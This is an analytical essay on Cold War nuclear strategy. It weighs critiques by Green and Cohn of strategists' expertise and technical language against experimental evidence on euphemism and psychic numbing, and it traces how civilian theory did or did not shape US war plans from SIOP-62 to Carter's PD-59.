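Green also worried more broadly about relying on leaders to see things as the theorists did. He argued that deterrence requires most decision-makers in all the major nuclear powers to act rationally most of the time, and to do so for the specific purposes of deterrence. He dismissed the hope that high office would make anybody behave this way. He saw no reason why Barry Goldwater, the Republican senator running for President who talked rather freely about nuclear weapons, would have to adopt a liberal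 professor's idea of rationality once in the White House.

### How expertise can silence objections

Green thought deterrence theory did more harm than most bad social science because the strategists were using science to answer a question about values. Whether to threaten millions of people to protect Western Europe depends on how one weighs Western Europe, those people's lives and the risk of war. He argued that the theorists could call deterrence "rational" only if they knew exactly what Americans valued, and they didn't. Their analyses described policies they already supported but didn't show that the policies were right.

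Citizens have good reason to defer to a bridge engineer. If they see a strategist in the same way, they will mistake his choice of values for a technical finding. Anyone who says that the United States should disarm will then seem not to have understood the problem, and officials can go on planning for nuclear war without having to answer him.

This differs from Rapoport's fear that strategic reasoning hardens people. On Green's account, a citizen may be as horrified by nuclear war as ever but keep quiet because she doesn't feel qualified. Nuclear war becomes easier to plan without becoming any more acceptable to her. A survey that found the public still horrified would therefore count against Rapoport's version of the normalization thesis but not against Green's.

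The two accounts also suggest different remedies. If detailed writing about war makes people callous, there should be less of it, whereas Green wanted strategists to write more modestly. He thought a scholar should set out the alternatives, point out how much of what passes for knowledge is conjecture, and claim only to have thought about the matter more carefully than most. Kahn could have accepted most of that, because he wanted laymen to judge between experts.

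Disarmament was Green's main example of an option the experts had pushed aside. Kahn argued that because almost anything could happen in a nuclear war, the country must prepare for all of it. Green thought the same premise was at least as good a reason to look desperately for ways to disarm. He also complained that Schelling, who in his early work had offered tacit bargaining as one possible way to improve matters, later presented it as the best way and treated general disarmament with disdain.

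Military writing of the time gives some support to the claim that objections came to look amateurish. In its 1963 survey of the nuclear debate, Air & Space Forces Magazine welcomed significant contributions from scientists outside the military but called much of the other writing irrelevant, too emotional or, "worse still, uninformed". In February 1964 it published *The Myth of Overkill*, in which the RAND physicist Katz (1964) attacked Seymour Melman, a Columbia professor who argued that the United States already had far more weapons than it needed. The editors told readers that Katz had "unimpeachable credentials".

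They also explained that they were addressing Melman's theories because these were "capturing the fancy" of certain members of Congress and other people who influenced policy. They would not have needed to write the article if politicians had simply deferred to the strategists. Disarmament also remained part of official discussion. In September 1961 President Kennedy presented a plan for general and complete disarmament to the United Nations, and Congress created an agency for arms control and disarmament in the same month. One can doubt how seriously Washington meant the plan, but opponents of nuclear weapons could hardly claim that the idea was excluded from debate.

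A weaker form of Green's claim fits this evidence better. Strategists did discuss reducing the danger, but mostly through arms control, which usually leaves both sides with nuclear weapons and aims to make war less likely. People who wanted to abolish the weapons could speak, but the specialists were discussing a different question.

### Whether poor estimates are better than none

The best reply to the charge of false science is in Wohlstetter's 1968 paper, though he did not write it to answer Green. He admitted that strategic studies involved large uncertainties and that every model introduced errors. He proposed making the errors run against the analyst's conclusion. An analyst who suspects that a planned system is bad should give it the benefit of every doubt. If it still does much worse than the alternative, the government has good reason to switch.

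This can work for shelters when an official doubts that they are worth building. The analyst assumes that half of them fail, that they cost twice as much as expected, and that the Soviet Union makes the kind of attack against which they help least. If they would still save five million lives in such a war, the estimate is useful even though nobody knows which attack is likely. It doesn't settle whether building shelters would make war more likely. A government has to decide whether to build them, and if it doesn't calculate, it still has to guess. Wohlstetter said that studies like his had been useful less because they were so good than because "the alternative of routine decision is so bad".

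The method does not support Kahn's larger claim that American society would survive. To support it this way, he would have had to assume the worst about food, disease and government and still find that society survived. He omitted the interactions among them, so he probably assumed favorable conditions instead.

Wohlstetter also acknowledged that his kind of analysis worked well when a few technical quantities determined the result, such as the effect of 50 or 100 missiles on ten undefended air bases, but badly when the result depended on morale, training and local conditions. He knew of no convincing analysis of a war between large armies. Whether a country could feed itself after a nuclear war seems much more like the second kind of problem. So Wohlstetter's own test supports Green about recovery, but it supports the strategists on narrower questions, such as whether a bomber force would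 survive an attack.

### Experts who disagreed

The strategists also disagreed openly with one another, which is another reason to doubt that they silenced everybody else. Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which RAND published, disputed the belief that deterrence would follow automatically once both sides had nuclear weapons, and Kahn attacked massive retaliation.

These disputes are evidence against the charge that the strategists closed off discussion, but they make the strategists' claim to be doing science harder to defend. Physicists also disagree, but they can usually name an experiment that would settle the question. No one could name an observation, short of a war, that would show Kahn was right about survival.

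On nuclear testing, at least, critics of the government's policy could cite scientists of their own. *From Activism to Apathy* recounts that in the 1950s Linus Pauling, Barry Commoner and other scientists warned that nuclear tests would cause leukemia, bone cancer and genetic damage. Pauling was a Nobel laureate in chemistry, so it was hard to dismiss him as an amateur.

Kahn also said he wanted to help the public join the discussion. In a passage that the Hudson Institute reprints, he wrote that creating a vocabulary for defence would be one of the most important ways to make it easier to discuss. Terms such as "first strike" and "second strike" helped laymen see distinctions they had missed. They might also have discouraged people who had something to say but did not know the terms.

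Without the civilian strategists, the public would have had to defer to the generals. Betts adds that an education in strategy may embolden civilians to question military judgements, as RAND's analysts did in the bomber study. Green could reply that one group of experts had only replaced another, but the civilians at least published some of their reasoning.

The strategists could also apply Green's standard to his own forecasts. He feared that a series of individually sensible military decisions might eventually lead to all-out nuclear war. This forecast is plausible, but he could not replicate it any more than Kahn could replicate a casualty estimate. Supporters of disarmament likewise had to guess whether governments would cheat and what would happen if one did.

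Some later critics of nuclear planning used much the same methods as the planners. The Cato Institute published an analysis of two hypothetical attacks on the United States, one on military targets and one on cities, and argued that earlier work had "greatly understated" the damage to society. That conclusion may well be right, given how many interactions the early studies left out. But accepting it means accepting that people can learn something from imagined nuclear wars, which Green came close to denying.

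Green could answer that he never claimed the authority of science for his own predictions. He had argued all along that if nobody can forecast the results of deterrence or disarmament, neither side should present its policy as an expert finding. This is a good reply, but it means his criticism gives no reason to prefer disarmament, because uncertainty about one policy is not evidence for the other.

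### How later scholars judged Green

Strategists did not welcome Green's work, although Bull, in his general defence of the profession, took questions about its methods seriously. In a 1982 book, Colin Gray, a strategist who had co-written an article on nuclear war called "Victory Is Possible", divided his field's critics into "friendly" and "unfriendly" and put Green and Rapoport among the unfriendly. *Nuclear strategy and political theory* (1985) comments that Gray "tacitly insulted" the two men, without attacking them personally, by associating them with naive and foolish positions. If that is fair, Gray treated his critics much as Green had said strategists would.

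Later writing on nuclear weapons is more sympathetic to parts of Green's case. *Thinking About Nuclear Weapons*, an article in Dissent, accuses strategists of inventing a "scenario" to show how the Soviet Union could exploit American vulnerability, and insists on the citizen's responsibility to choose. Weiner (2023) says deterrence supplied a rationale for needing nuclear weapons. That is close to Green's view that the theory justified a policy people already favoured, though a theory can do that and still be true.

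Historians can now compare deterrence theory with what governments did. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Mahnken introduces a discussion of *The Revolution that Failed*, a book in which Brendan Rittenhouse Green (a different Green) questions how far Cold War theories about mutual assured destruction explain the nuclear competition between the superpowers. Such work suggests that scholars can check at least some of deterrence theory against evidence. Philip Green was right that the theorists of the early 1960s hadn't done this, but if he thought nobody ever could, he was too pessimistic.

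The 1985 article also describes how deference might feel to an academic outside the field. When fear of war rises, the author writes, these academics start to follow the nuclear debate, perhaps for reassurance, because "if the 'experts' seem calm" everybody else may be able to relax. The author thought handing the subject back to the specialists would be a mistake even if they were calm.

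## Whether technical language dulls moral judgement

Carol Cohn (1987), in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, tried to explain how defence intellectuals could discuss nuclear war so calmly. In the summer of 1984 she was one of 48 college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons, strategy and arms control. Defence intellectuals gave the lectures, and she was aghast at how matter-of-fact they were about nuclear war. She then spent a year at a university centre for defence technology and arms control, attending lectures, talking with analysts, and interviewing graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

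Carol Cohn liked the defence analysts she met and found many of them charming, funny and decent. She came to think that their specialised vocabulary helped decent people plan for mass killing, and she soon began thinking in it herself.

### What Cohn heard and learned to say

Her paper records dozens of terms, including these:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Clean bomb | A bomb that releases more of its energy as blast and less as radiation |
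| Countervalue attack | An attack on cities |
| Collateral damage | Human deaths |
| Surgically clean strike | A counterforce attack that supposedly destroys little except weapons or command centres |
| Footprint | The pattern in which one missile's warheads land |
| Christmas tree farm | The part of a Trident submarine that holds the missiles |
| Kneecap | The plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war |

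Some of these terms are euphemisms. "Surgically clean" is a misleading one, since government estimates of the deaths from such an attack ranged from 2 million to 50 million. Others are only nicknames. "Kneecap" came from the initials of the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, and people said it with some derision because few believed the president would have time to board the plane. Cohn thought the joke let them keep working with an idea they might otherwise have rejected. Kahn's joke-filled briefings may have had the same effect on officers.

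Carol Cohn found the language of nuclear strategists fun to learn. The words were quick and racy, and using them well gave her a feeling of control. The more she talked this way, the less nuclear war frightened her, and she could discuss the weapons for days without once thinking about the people they would burn. She might get excited about a new strategic argument for promising not to use nuclear weapons first, then be appalled a day or two later that she had needed more than the moral argument.

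She also tried asking well-informed questions in ordinary English, but the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she switched to phrases like "escalation dominance" and "subholocaust engagements", they gave her long, detailed answers. But some of her own questions had no place in these conversations. Nobody could say "peace" and still sound like a professional, and the nearest available term, "strategic stability", referred to the numbers and types of weapons on each side. The analysts would not have denied that it was worth asking whether nuclear weapons really protected anybody's way of life, but they would have said it was a separate question, outside their expertise.

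In her best example, each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. If the attacker fires 200 missiles, it destroys 100 and has 800 left against 900. If its missiles carry ten warheads each, it can destroy the same 100 by firing only 20, and it has 980 left against 900. The columnist Charles Krauthammer had concluded from the single-warhead case that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed". Cohn could not see how a country could be better off after perhaps a thousand nuclear explosions on its own soil, until she realised that the calculation counted weapons but not people.

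She was right about the wording but a little unfair about the purpose. Strategists counted surviving weapons to find out whether a frightened government would gain by shooting first. If it wouldn't, many people are safer. But someone who does this calculation often enough may forget what "worse off" leaves out. Krauthammer was writing in a general political magazine, so by 1985 this way of talking had spread well beyond specialists.

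### What one observer can show

Cohn used participant observation, which means joining a group to study it. This method can reveal things that nobody would have thought to put in a questionnaire, such as the pleasure of saying "slick'ems" for submarine-launched cruise missiles, but it is poorly suited to finding out how common something is or what caused it. Cohn studied one centre and had no comparison group. Her fear might have faded after a year of discussing any frightening subject every day, whatever the vocabulary. She also noticed that the workshop's luxurious rooms and the lecturers' stories about presidents made her feel close to power, which could have changed her outlook even without the jargon.

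Interviewing students at different stages of training could in principle have shown whether training changes people. But the paper doesn't compare answers across stages, and students who disliked the work may have left before finishing.

Carol Cohn's most telling evidence is about her own thinking, and it supports both sides. She arrived opposed to American nuclear policy and determined to remember the reality behind the words, yet found that she couldn't keep it in mind. But she still opposed the policy when she left. A year among the strategists changed what she paid attention to and, for a while, how frightened she was, but it didn't persuade her that using nuclear weapons was acceptable.

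Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, gives a similar account nearly forty years after Cohn's. She read Cohn's paper as a student and later became a nuclear scholar herself. Despite the paper's warning, she has caught herself feeling frustrated with outsiders who recoil from the jargon and fall silent, although she thinks recoiling is probably the most normal response. But she also says that the closest thing to a fistfight she has seen among nuclear policy professionals was over the morality of civilian deaths in a "limited" nuclear exchange. People fluent in the language evidently still argue about the victims. She leaves open, as a question for research, whether sanitized language makes decision-makers more willing to use nuclear weapons.

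### How the words might do it

Suppose a young physicist's first job is to compare two ways of attacking missile silos near a city. Her spreadsheet has columns for warheads and silos but none for people, so the abstraction hides the victims. In her report she calls the deaths collateral damage, a euphemism that makes the attack seem less like killing. After a few months she uses the terms easily, and her colleagues begin to treat her as one of them. She then doesn't ask whether anybody ought to attack targets near that city, because she would sound like an amateur and might lose their acceptance.

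This is the most plausible way technical language could support the normalization thesis, but any step in the argument could fail. She may stop picturing the victims and still think the attack would be monstrous. She may also keep quiet in meetings without changing her mind, but that would be closer to Philip Green's worry about deference than to Rapoport's worry about hardened consciences.

The account also fits the analysts working in 1984 better than it fits Kahn. He defended dispassionate prose, but he rarely softened his descriptions of deaths, and much of the anger at him was about his bluntness. If his writing dulled anyone's judgement, his use of numbers is a more likely cause than euphemisms.

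### Numbers and victims

Some experiments suggest that people judge an attack differently when they can picture its results. The War Prevention Initiative, summarising 2018 surveys of Americans, reports that vivid information about the weapons' effects made people less likely to support a strike. However, vivid descriptions usually contain more facts as well as more feeling, and either could have changed people's answers.

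The psychologist Paul Slovic has studied "psychic numbing", the weakening of feeling as the number of victims grows. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), he observed that people will go to great lengths to rescue one person in trouble but often become indifferent to someone who is one of many. He described reported death tolls as dry statistics that produce no emotion.

But this research is about failing to help. Ignoring a report of a distant massacre doesn't make someone readier to order one. Slovic also wrote that because feelings are unreliable, societies must turn to moral argument and international law; he did not conclude that people need to feel more. A strategist could agree with much of that. If all large death tolls feel about the same, somebody has to point out that they aren't, as Kahn tried to do.

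*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether people become numb to the scale of deaths in a nuclear attack. The study gave 2,957 American adults a story about a war with Iran that the United States was going to win anyway. Some chose between continuing the ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 31.6 percent preferred the strike. Others had the same choice with a strike that would kill 2 million, and 27.6 percent preferred it, a drop of only four percentage points for twenty times as many deaths.

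People are sometimes more sensitive to the number of deaths. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* reports an experiment in which Americans favoured strikes with fewer civilian casualties even when these were less likely to succeed. The two results are consistent if people can rank death tolls side by side but have little sense of a single large number. In the Iran study, all participants later saw both strikes together, and only about one in twenty chose the larger.

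This later stage, in which everyone chose among the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger strike, also produced a more worrying result. Of the people who had first considered only the larger strike, 40.0 percent chose one of the two nuclear options, compared with 32.2 percent of those who had first considered only the smaller one. Slovic and colleagues had assigned people to the two groups at random, so the difference most likely comes from which strike they had seen first. Killing 100,000 people looked better to those who had just been thinking about killing 2 million, and one of them called it "kind of like a bargain".

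Kahn presented wars to his readers in much the same order, beginning with the all-out war they already imagined and then moving to smaller ones. If the result also holds for readers of strategy, a humane wish to limit a war could make starting one a little easier to accept. But euphemism played no part in the result, because participants were told plainly how many civilians would die. The article also criticizes official phrases such as "low-yield options" for sanitizing nuclear violence. That criticism may well be true, but the experiment didn't test it. It varied the deaths and the choices, and didn't use those phrases.

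### Softer words

The clearest evidence on euphemism comes from studies unrelated to nuclear weapons. In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) had 1,906 US residents judge actions described in more or less agreeable terms. People judged an action more favourably when it was called "enhanced interrogation", for example, than when it was called "torture". *Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool*, an experiment with six scenarios about corporate behaviour, also found that euphemisms made unethical practices more acceptable.

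These readers may not have been making a mistake. In a review of research on wording, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) ask whether such effects threaten people's autonomy or are a rational response to what the words convey. Someone who reads "enhanced interrogation" may reasonably picture something milder than someone who reads "torture", and so judge it less harshly. If this inference explained the whole effect, the effect should disappear once readers know exactly what the interrogators did. In a conference poster with the same title as their paper, *Controlling the Narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2022) found that knowing more about the action reduced the effect but did not remove it. Inference therefore seems to explain only part of the effect, and the pleasant sound of the words may also contribute.

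Strategists know precisely what a countervalue attack is, and that knowledge ought to protect them to some extent from having their moral judgement dulled by technical language. A technical term can even be more informative to an expert than plain English, since "counterforce" specifies the targets of an attack.

Strategists speak these words as well as hear them. Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues (2015) consider a driver who hints at a bribe to a policeman without offering one outright. The usual explanation is that hinting protects him from punishment, but they suggest it may also help him keep believing he is doing nothing wrong. If so, a euphemism might most affect the person who uses it. This is closer to the charge against the strategists than any effect on newspaper readers.

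There is less evidence about war itself. *Human or not?* argues that politicians can influence public attitudes to foreign civilian casualties by using sanitized language that hides the fact that a human being has died. More recently, *Nuclear euphemisms*, on the political science blog The Loop, argues that "deterrence" has itself become a euphemism. It says that the Trump administration presented the bombing of Iran and Venezuela as deterrence, and warns that a government could defend using small nuclear weapons in the same way. Calling a bombing "deterrence" does hide something, but this is an argument about how officials might use a word, and nobody has shown that the word made those bombings easier to order.

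### The price of asking

The claim that members are penalized for dissent rests almost entirely on testimony. The closest thing to a test is Cohn's attempt to speak English, in which she was treated very differently depending on her vocabulary. In *The Language of Nuclear Weapons*, Francis retells a story from one of Cohn's later essays about a strategist who mentioned the people a nuclear attack would kill and said afterwards that he had felt "like a woman". He had learned that it was embarrassing to mention the victims, but he plainly had not forgotten them, so his silence is poor evidence about what he believed.

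Experts in every profession adjust their answers to the vocabulary of the person asking. A cardiologist will give a simpler answer to a patient who talks about his "ticker" than to one who asks about his ejection fraction, because the cardiologist is guessing, usually correctly, how much the patient knows. Fluency in technical language can also make dissent easier, as it did for Rapoport. Cohn found the nuclear analysts' language worth learning partly because it helped her challenge their claim to be the rational ones.

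### Detached people and angry ones

Plenty of people, however, talk coolly about terrible things without coming to want them. Military doctors sorting the wounded use the word "expectant" for someone they think will die whatever they do. An emergency planner who works out how many body bags a city needs is not hoping for an earthquake. These examples refute the idea that detached language creates a wish to do harm. They don't clear the strategists completely, because the doctors and the planner, like Kahn's surgeon, are doing work meant to save lives.

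Some strategists also used their training to argue for restraint. Schelling co-wrote one of the early books on arms control. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning while at RAND, spent much of his later life campaigning against nuclear weapons. Schelling fits Cohn's account, because she said that hawks and doves alike learned the language and enjoyed it. She objected that it led people to compare good nuclear weapons with bad ones instead of asking whether to have any. Ellsberg is harder to reconcile with her argument, though his example doesn't show that it is easy to abandon that way of thinking.

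Emotive language can distort choices too. In the Iran study, 13.8 percent preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians when the story didn't mention American deaths. That rose to more than 20 percent when the story put 100 American soldiers at risk, and to half when it put 40,000 at risk. The number of soldiers can reasonably matter, but it is hard to see how saving 100 of them could justify killing a thousand times as many civilians. Many of those who wanted to kill 2 million people were angry and blunt. One wrote, "Kill every single one of them". Slovic and colleagues still recommend making nuclear harm more vivid to decision-makers, though their own results suggest that the effect would depend heavily on whose deaths a president pictures.

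People's feelings about a vivid story may also differ from what they really think. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo*, argue that ordinary survey questions measure reasoned opinions, while dramatic scenarios measure emotional attitudes. A strategist could fairly question whether emotional attitudes should govern a nuclear crisis.

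### From volunteers to experts

The volunteers in these experiments read a few paragraphs, whereas a strategist uses the same words for twenty years among colleagues who also use them. Repetition might strengthen the words' effect on moral judgement, as newcomers to Cohn's centre suggested when they told her that after a while "you stop hearing it". It might also weaken the effect, because a euphemism that everybody understands loses some of its power to mislead. Most newspaper readers now know, for example, that "collateral damage" means dead civilians.

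Experts also differ from volunteers in what they know and in having chosen the work. In ordinary life, people usually hear the other side's words too, so an effect that appears after a single reading may not last. *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (Sagan and Valentino 2025) studies how Americans respond to conflicting messages about using nuclear weapons, which is a more realistic test than a single message.

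The experiments therefore make it plausible that the strategists' vocabulary had some effect on the people who used it, but they do not show how large the effect was. Nor do they show that years of using that vocabulary would make an expert more willing to start a nuclear war. RAND's political games are a reason for caution about that conclusion, because the staff still made moral judgements while playing them.

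Researchers could gather better evidence through survey experiments. Smetana, of Charles University in Prague, helped run one on British members of parliament and on British and American officials that varied the level of public support for a nuclear strike. Another experiment could describe the same strike to similar people in either technical or plain language. Better still, researchers could follow students of strategy from before their training until some years into their careers, and compare them with students of other subjects.

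Even that would only show how technical language affects the experts. Cohn came to believe that the language justified nuclear decisions far more often than it shaped them. If she was right, a strategist could lose all feeling for the victims without changing how many weapons his country built or where it aimed them.

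## Whether strategy writing changed war plans and leaders' choices

Historians can partly check Cohn's suspicion that strategic language justified nuclear decisions more than it shaped them, because many documents behind the American war plans are now public. To credit or blame a piece of writing for a change in a plan, a historian has to show that the idea came before the change, that it reached the planners through some channel, such as an adviser or a memo, and that they probably wouldn't have made the change anyway.

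The third question, whether strategy writing changed war plans and leaders' choices, is the hardest to answer. Generals, scientists and presidents had their own reasons for wanting different plans and could reach a strategist's conclusion without reading him. The kind of change also matters, since a new option may make a nuclear attack easier to order, reduce the number of people it would kill, or both. Strategists gave secret advice as well as publishing, and a private briefing in which a RAND analyst persuaded an official would show that civilian theory mattered, but not that published writing did.

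### The first SIOP

Kahn's book can't have shaped the first SIOP. Military planners wrote the plan in about four months at Strategic Air Command headquarters in Nebraska and finished in December 1960, around the time the book appeared. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes the plan as essentially one enormous attack on military targets and cities in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. If the United States struck first, on warning of a coming Soviet attack, its full force would deliver over 3,200 nuclear weapons to 1,060 targets. If it retaliated with only its alert forces, it would deliver 1,706 weapons to 725 targets.

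In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that the full attack would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union, about half its population, along with 104 million in China and more than 2.6 million in Poland, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). Other estimates were higher. Burr cites one of 285 million Russians and Chinese, and Drèze (2025), in *Strategic Thinking and the Nuclear Garden Path*, repeats Daniel Ellsberg's recollection that one rough estimate of expected casualties was 600 million. The totals depend on which countries an estimate covers and whether it includes people who die later. The Joint Chiefs nevertheless expected an American first strike to severely damage only 42 percent of Soviet strategic forces.

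The plan had sixteen options, but they depended on how much warning there was. The first launched the alert force immediately, and the last allowed 28 hours to launch everything. The options were of little use to a president who wanted to fight a small nuclear war.

Much of the excess came from the planners' demand for a 95 percent assurance of destroying the targets that directly threatened the United States. If each weapon had a hypothetical 60 percent chance of reaching and destroying its target, two weapons would raise the chance to 84 percent, three to about 94 percent and four to about 97 percent, so the planners would need four. If all four arrived, the last three would add fire and fallout but hardly any military gain. The plan's criteria required three 80-kiloton weapons to destroy a city like Nagasaki, where the actual bomb was 22 kilotons.

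Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director of the planning staff from 1962, later gave a less technical explanation for the overkill, saying that it had built up the Strategic Air Command's prestige and "created the need for more forces, for a larger budget".

The strongest early objections came from inside the government too. Eisenhower said his first report on the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". George Kistiakowsky, his science adviser, questioned the damage criteria, and Army and Navy leaders worried about fallout on friendly countries. This fits Freedman's remark in *Social Science and the Cold War* that non-military expertise on nuclear weapons policy came mainly through the President's Scientific Advisory Committee. Civilians other than RAND's strategists were also giving advice, and some of them were perhaps more important.

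Military officers didn't need defence intellectuals to teach them detached language. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing they gave President Kennedy that September, calls the plan "the optimum employment of the US atomic delivery forces". This first SIOP was the sort of plan that Kahn had mocked as a "wargasm", and the officers who wrote it had not adopted theories of limited war. It therefore counts against the claim that those theories made mass killing possible to plan.

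### "No cities", and back again

The evidence that the civilians influenced the next plan is much stronger. Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in January 1961 and wanted more choices. In May the Joint Chiefs sent their commanders a Pentagon memo asking for ways to hold forces in reserve and to avoid attacking cities. Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, reports that Ellsberg had drafted the memo.

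The Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), once top secret, describes the new instructions that planners received on 30 October 1961. The planners had to divide the war into three tasks: destroying Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces, destroying other military forces outside the main cities, and attacking military and industrial targets inside those cities. The president could order the first task alone, the first two, or all three, and could spare China or any of the smaller communist countries. Two of the five options were for striking first on warning of an attack, and three were for responding to one.

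McNamara told NATO ministers at a closed meeting in Athens in May 1962, and the public at the University of Michigan on 16 June, that in a nuclear war the United States should aim mainly at the enemy's military forces, not its population. He argued that this would give the Soviet Union a strong reason to spare American cities. People call this the "no cities" speech, although American missiles could still destroy Soviet cities later.

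The idea came before the change and had a clear route into the plan, since Burr says that Pentagon officials and RAND consultants had developed the concept. A smaller plan might have emerged without RAND, because the Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific had all complained that the first plan was too destructive, and the Atlantic commander's representative also wanted a shorter target list and a reserve. But the official history records no officer asking to spare cities at first so that the threat to destroy them could influence Soviet decisions. That is a strategist's idea, so this is probably the best case of civilian theory changing an American war plan.

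The evidence that published books had influence is weaker. Officials and consultants worked mostly through memos and briefings, and the planners had their instructions more than seven months before the Michigan speech. Kahn's book may have made such ideas more familiar in Washington, but archives contain little evidence of that kind of influence.

The new plan, SIOP-63, added options for using nuclear weapons and reduced the killing planned under some of them. It is doubtful how much of that reduction would have survived a real war. If the options competed for forces, planners had instructions to favour the fifth, which attacked everything. They also had to keep enough weapons to do significant damage to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. One insider later described the plan's options as "five choices for massive retaliation". When the plan took effect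 on 1 August 1962, it committed 3,419 weapons, slightly more than the full force of the first plan.

The planners doubted the scheme would work. Nobody knew whether the Soviet Union would spare cities in return, and the planners thought nuclear attacks would probably wreck the communications a president needed to control a limited war. They were also wary of outsiders. In August 1961 General Thomas Power, who ran both the planning staff and the Strategic Air Command, learned that civilian organizations had taken part in a Navy war game of the existing plan. He stopped his own staff's hand-played games and had the information destroyed, and the Joint Chiefs then banned civilian contractors from games of current plans.

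By the middle of the decade, McNamara was talking about assured destruction instead. "No cities" had given the Air Force an argument for buying missiles indefinitely, because every new Soviet missile was another target. Assured destruction let him say when the country had enough. This doctrine also came from civilian analysts, and it measured success by civilian deaths. Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, gives one version of the standard as the ability to kill 33 percent of the Soviet population in a second strike.

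McNamara's speeches gave the impression that the country had changed its strategy twice, but his change of language hardly affected the targets. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction* (2018), a review in June 1964 kept the option of destroying the Soviet Union as a "viable" society, and military targets also remained in the plan. SIOP-63 set the pattern for American planning until the mid-1970s.

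### Limited options under Nixon

Richard Nixon heard his first briefing on the plan a week after taking office in January 1969. He and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, thought the options too large to threaten believably in a crisis. Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, gives approximate figures for the plan two years later:

| Option in 1971 | Weapons | Installations |
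|---|---|---|
| First strike on nuclear forces outside cities and on high-level command centres | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| First strike on those and other military forces outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| First strike on all of these and on urban targets | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliation against military targets outside cities | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliation against all of these and urban targets | 4,000 | 6,400 |

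The smallest option used about as many weapons as the entire first SIOP. So ten years after civilians had started asking for flexibility, the president had no ready-made plan for using just a few nuclear weapons in response to an attack on Western Europe.

Kissinger asked the Pentagon for smaller options and for several years got very little. The Joint Chiefs argued in 1969 that the existing war plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. A Pentagon study began in 1972, and in January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which ordered a "wide range of limited nuclear employment options". These were meant to show an enemy that the United States was serious but wanted to exercise restraint, reasoning that was familiar from the writings of Kahn and Schelling.

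Strategy writing could have reached policymakers in several ways. Kissinger had made his name in 1957 with *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, which defended limited nuclear war, and James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense in 1974, had been a RAND analyst. RAND and the Air Force had been working on studies of "selective nuclear operations" since the late 1960s. An Air Force general who promoted them accepted that using a few nuclear weapons would increase the pressure for an all-out attack, but believed the pressure against one would be stronger. Burr thinks these studies "possibly influenced" the Pentagon panel, and it is unclear whether Kissinger knew about them.

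Kissinger's career suggests one way public writing can matter even if no official takes an option straight from a book: a book makes its author's reputation, and the reputation helps him get a job. But Nixon might well have wanted smaller options whoever advised him, because Soviet forces had grown so much that a threat of all-out war had become very hard to believe. After an exercise in May 1969, Nixon's chief of staff noted that the president seemed worried about "the lightly tossed about millions of deaths". Officials looked for strikes they might be willing to order partly because mass killing horrified them, which is nearly the reverse of what the normalization thesis describes.

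On paper, NSDM-242 increased the options for using nuclear weapons and reduced the planned killing. Amadae points out that the reduction was partly in name only. Officials said they no longer targeted "population per se", but they wanted to be able to hold back attacks on vital targets and threaten those targets later. They also planned to prevent the Soviet economy from recovering after a war. That meant destroying factories, which are mostly in cities, and so killing the people who live nearby.

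The military didn't carry out even the formal restraint. In the discussion of nuclear history that Mahnken introduced, Scott Sagan says officials discovered in the 1980s that the planning staff had adopted a definition of "city" without telling the White House. Under that definition, if a president had ordered a strike that spared cities, "all of those cities would nevertheless have been obliterated". The civilians had won the argument about the directive, but the president would have ordered something quite different from what he intended.

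Even Kissinger professed to have lost faith in the arguments for limited options, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War*. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, thought the government had not effectively carried out a number of the actions NSDM-242 specified, according to a memo in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy*.

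### Carter's directive

Jimmy Carter came into office hoping to reduce nuclear weapons, but in July 1980 he signed *Presidential Directive/NSC-59* (PD-59), the most explicit of the war-fighting directives. PD-59 ordered improvements in forces and planning to achieve "a high degree of flexibility, enduring survivability, and adequate performance" during a nuclear war (Carter, 1980). If deterrence failed, the United States had to be able to fight well enough to keep the enemy from achieving its aims.

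The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) describes how the directive's drafters imagined a nuclear war. The United States would use reconnaissance systems to find Soviet armies on the move, strike them with nuclear weapons, and then look again. William Odom, a military aide who helped write the directive, expected a war to last for days or weeks because leaders would realise how few weapons they had and would not want to "waste" them. The directive also included an option to launch on warning, before any Soviet warheads had landed, although some White House staff thought this "operationally a very dangerous thing".

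Some of Kahn's reasoning had certainly reached the White House by then. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, argued at a 1979 meeting that all-out nuclear war became more likely if "all out spasm war" was the only kind the country could fight. Kahn had used both the argument and the word "spasm" for years, but by 1979 they were common among nuclear strategists, so Brzezinski may not have got them from him. The Harvard Crimson's *Local Experts Disagree on Nuclear Strategy* quotes Samuel Huntington, who had worked for Carter's National Security Council, calling the directive the "culmination" of ten years of research and evolution.

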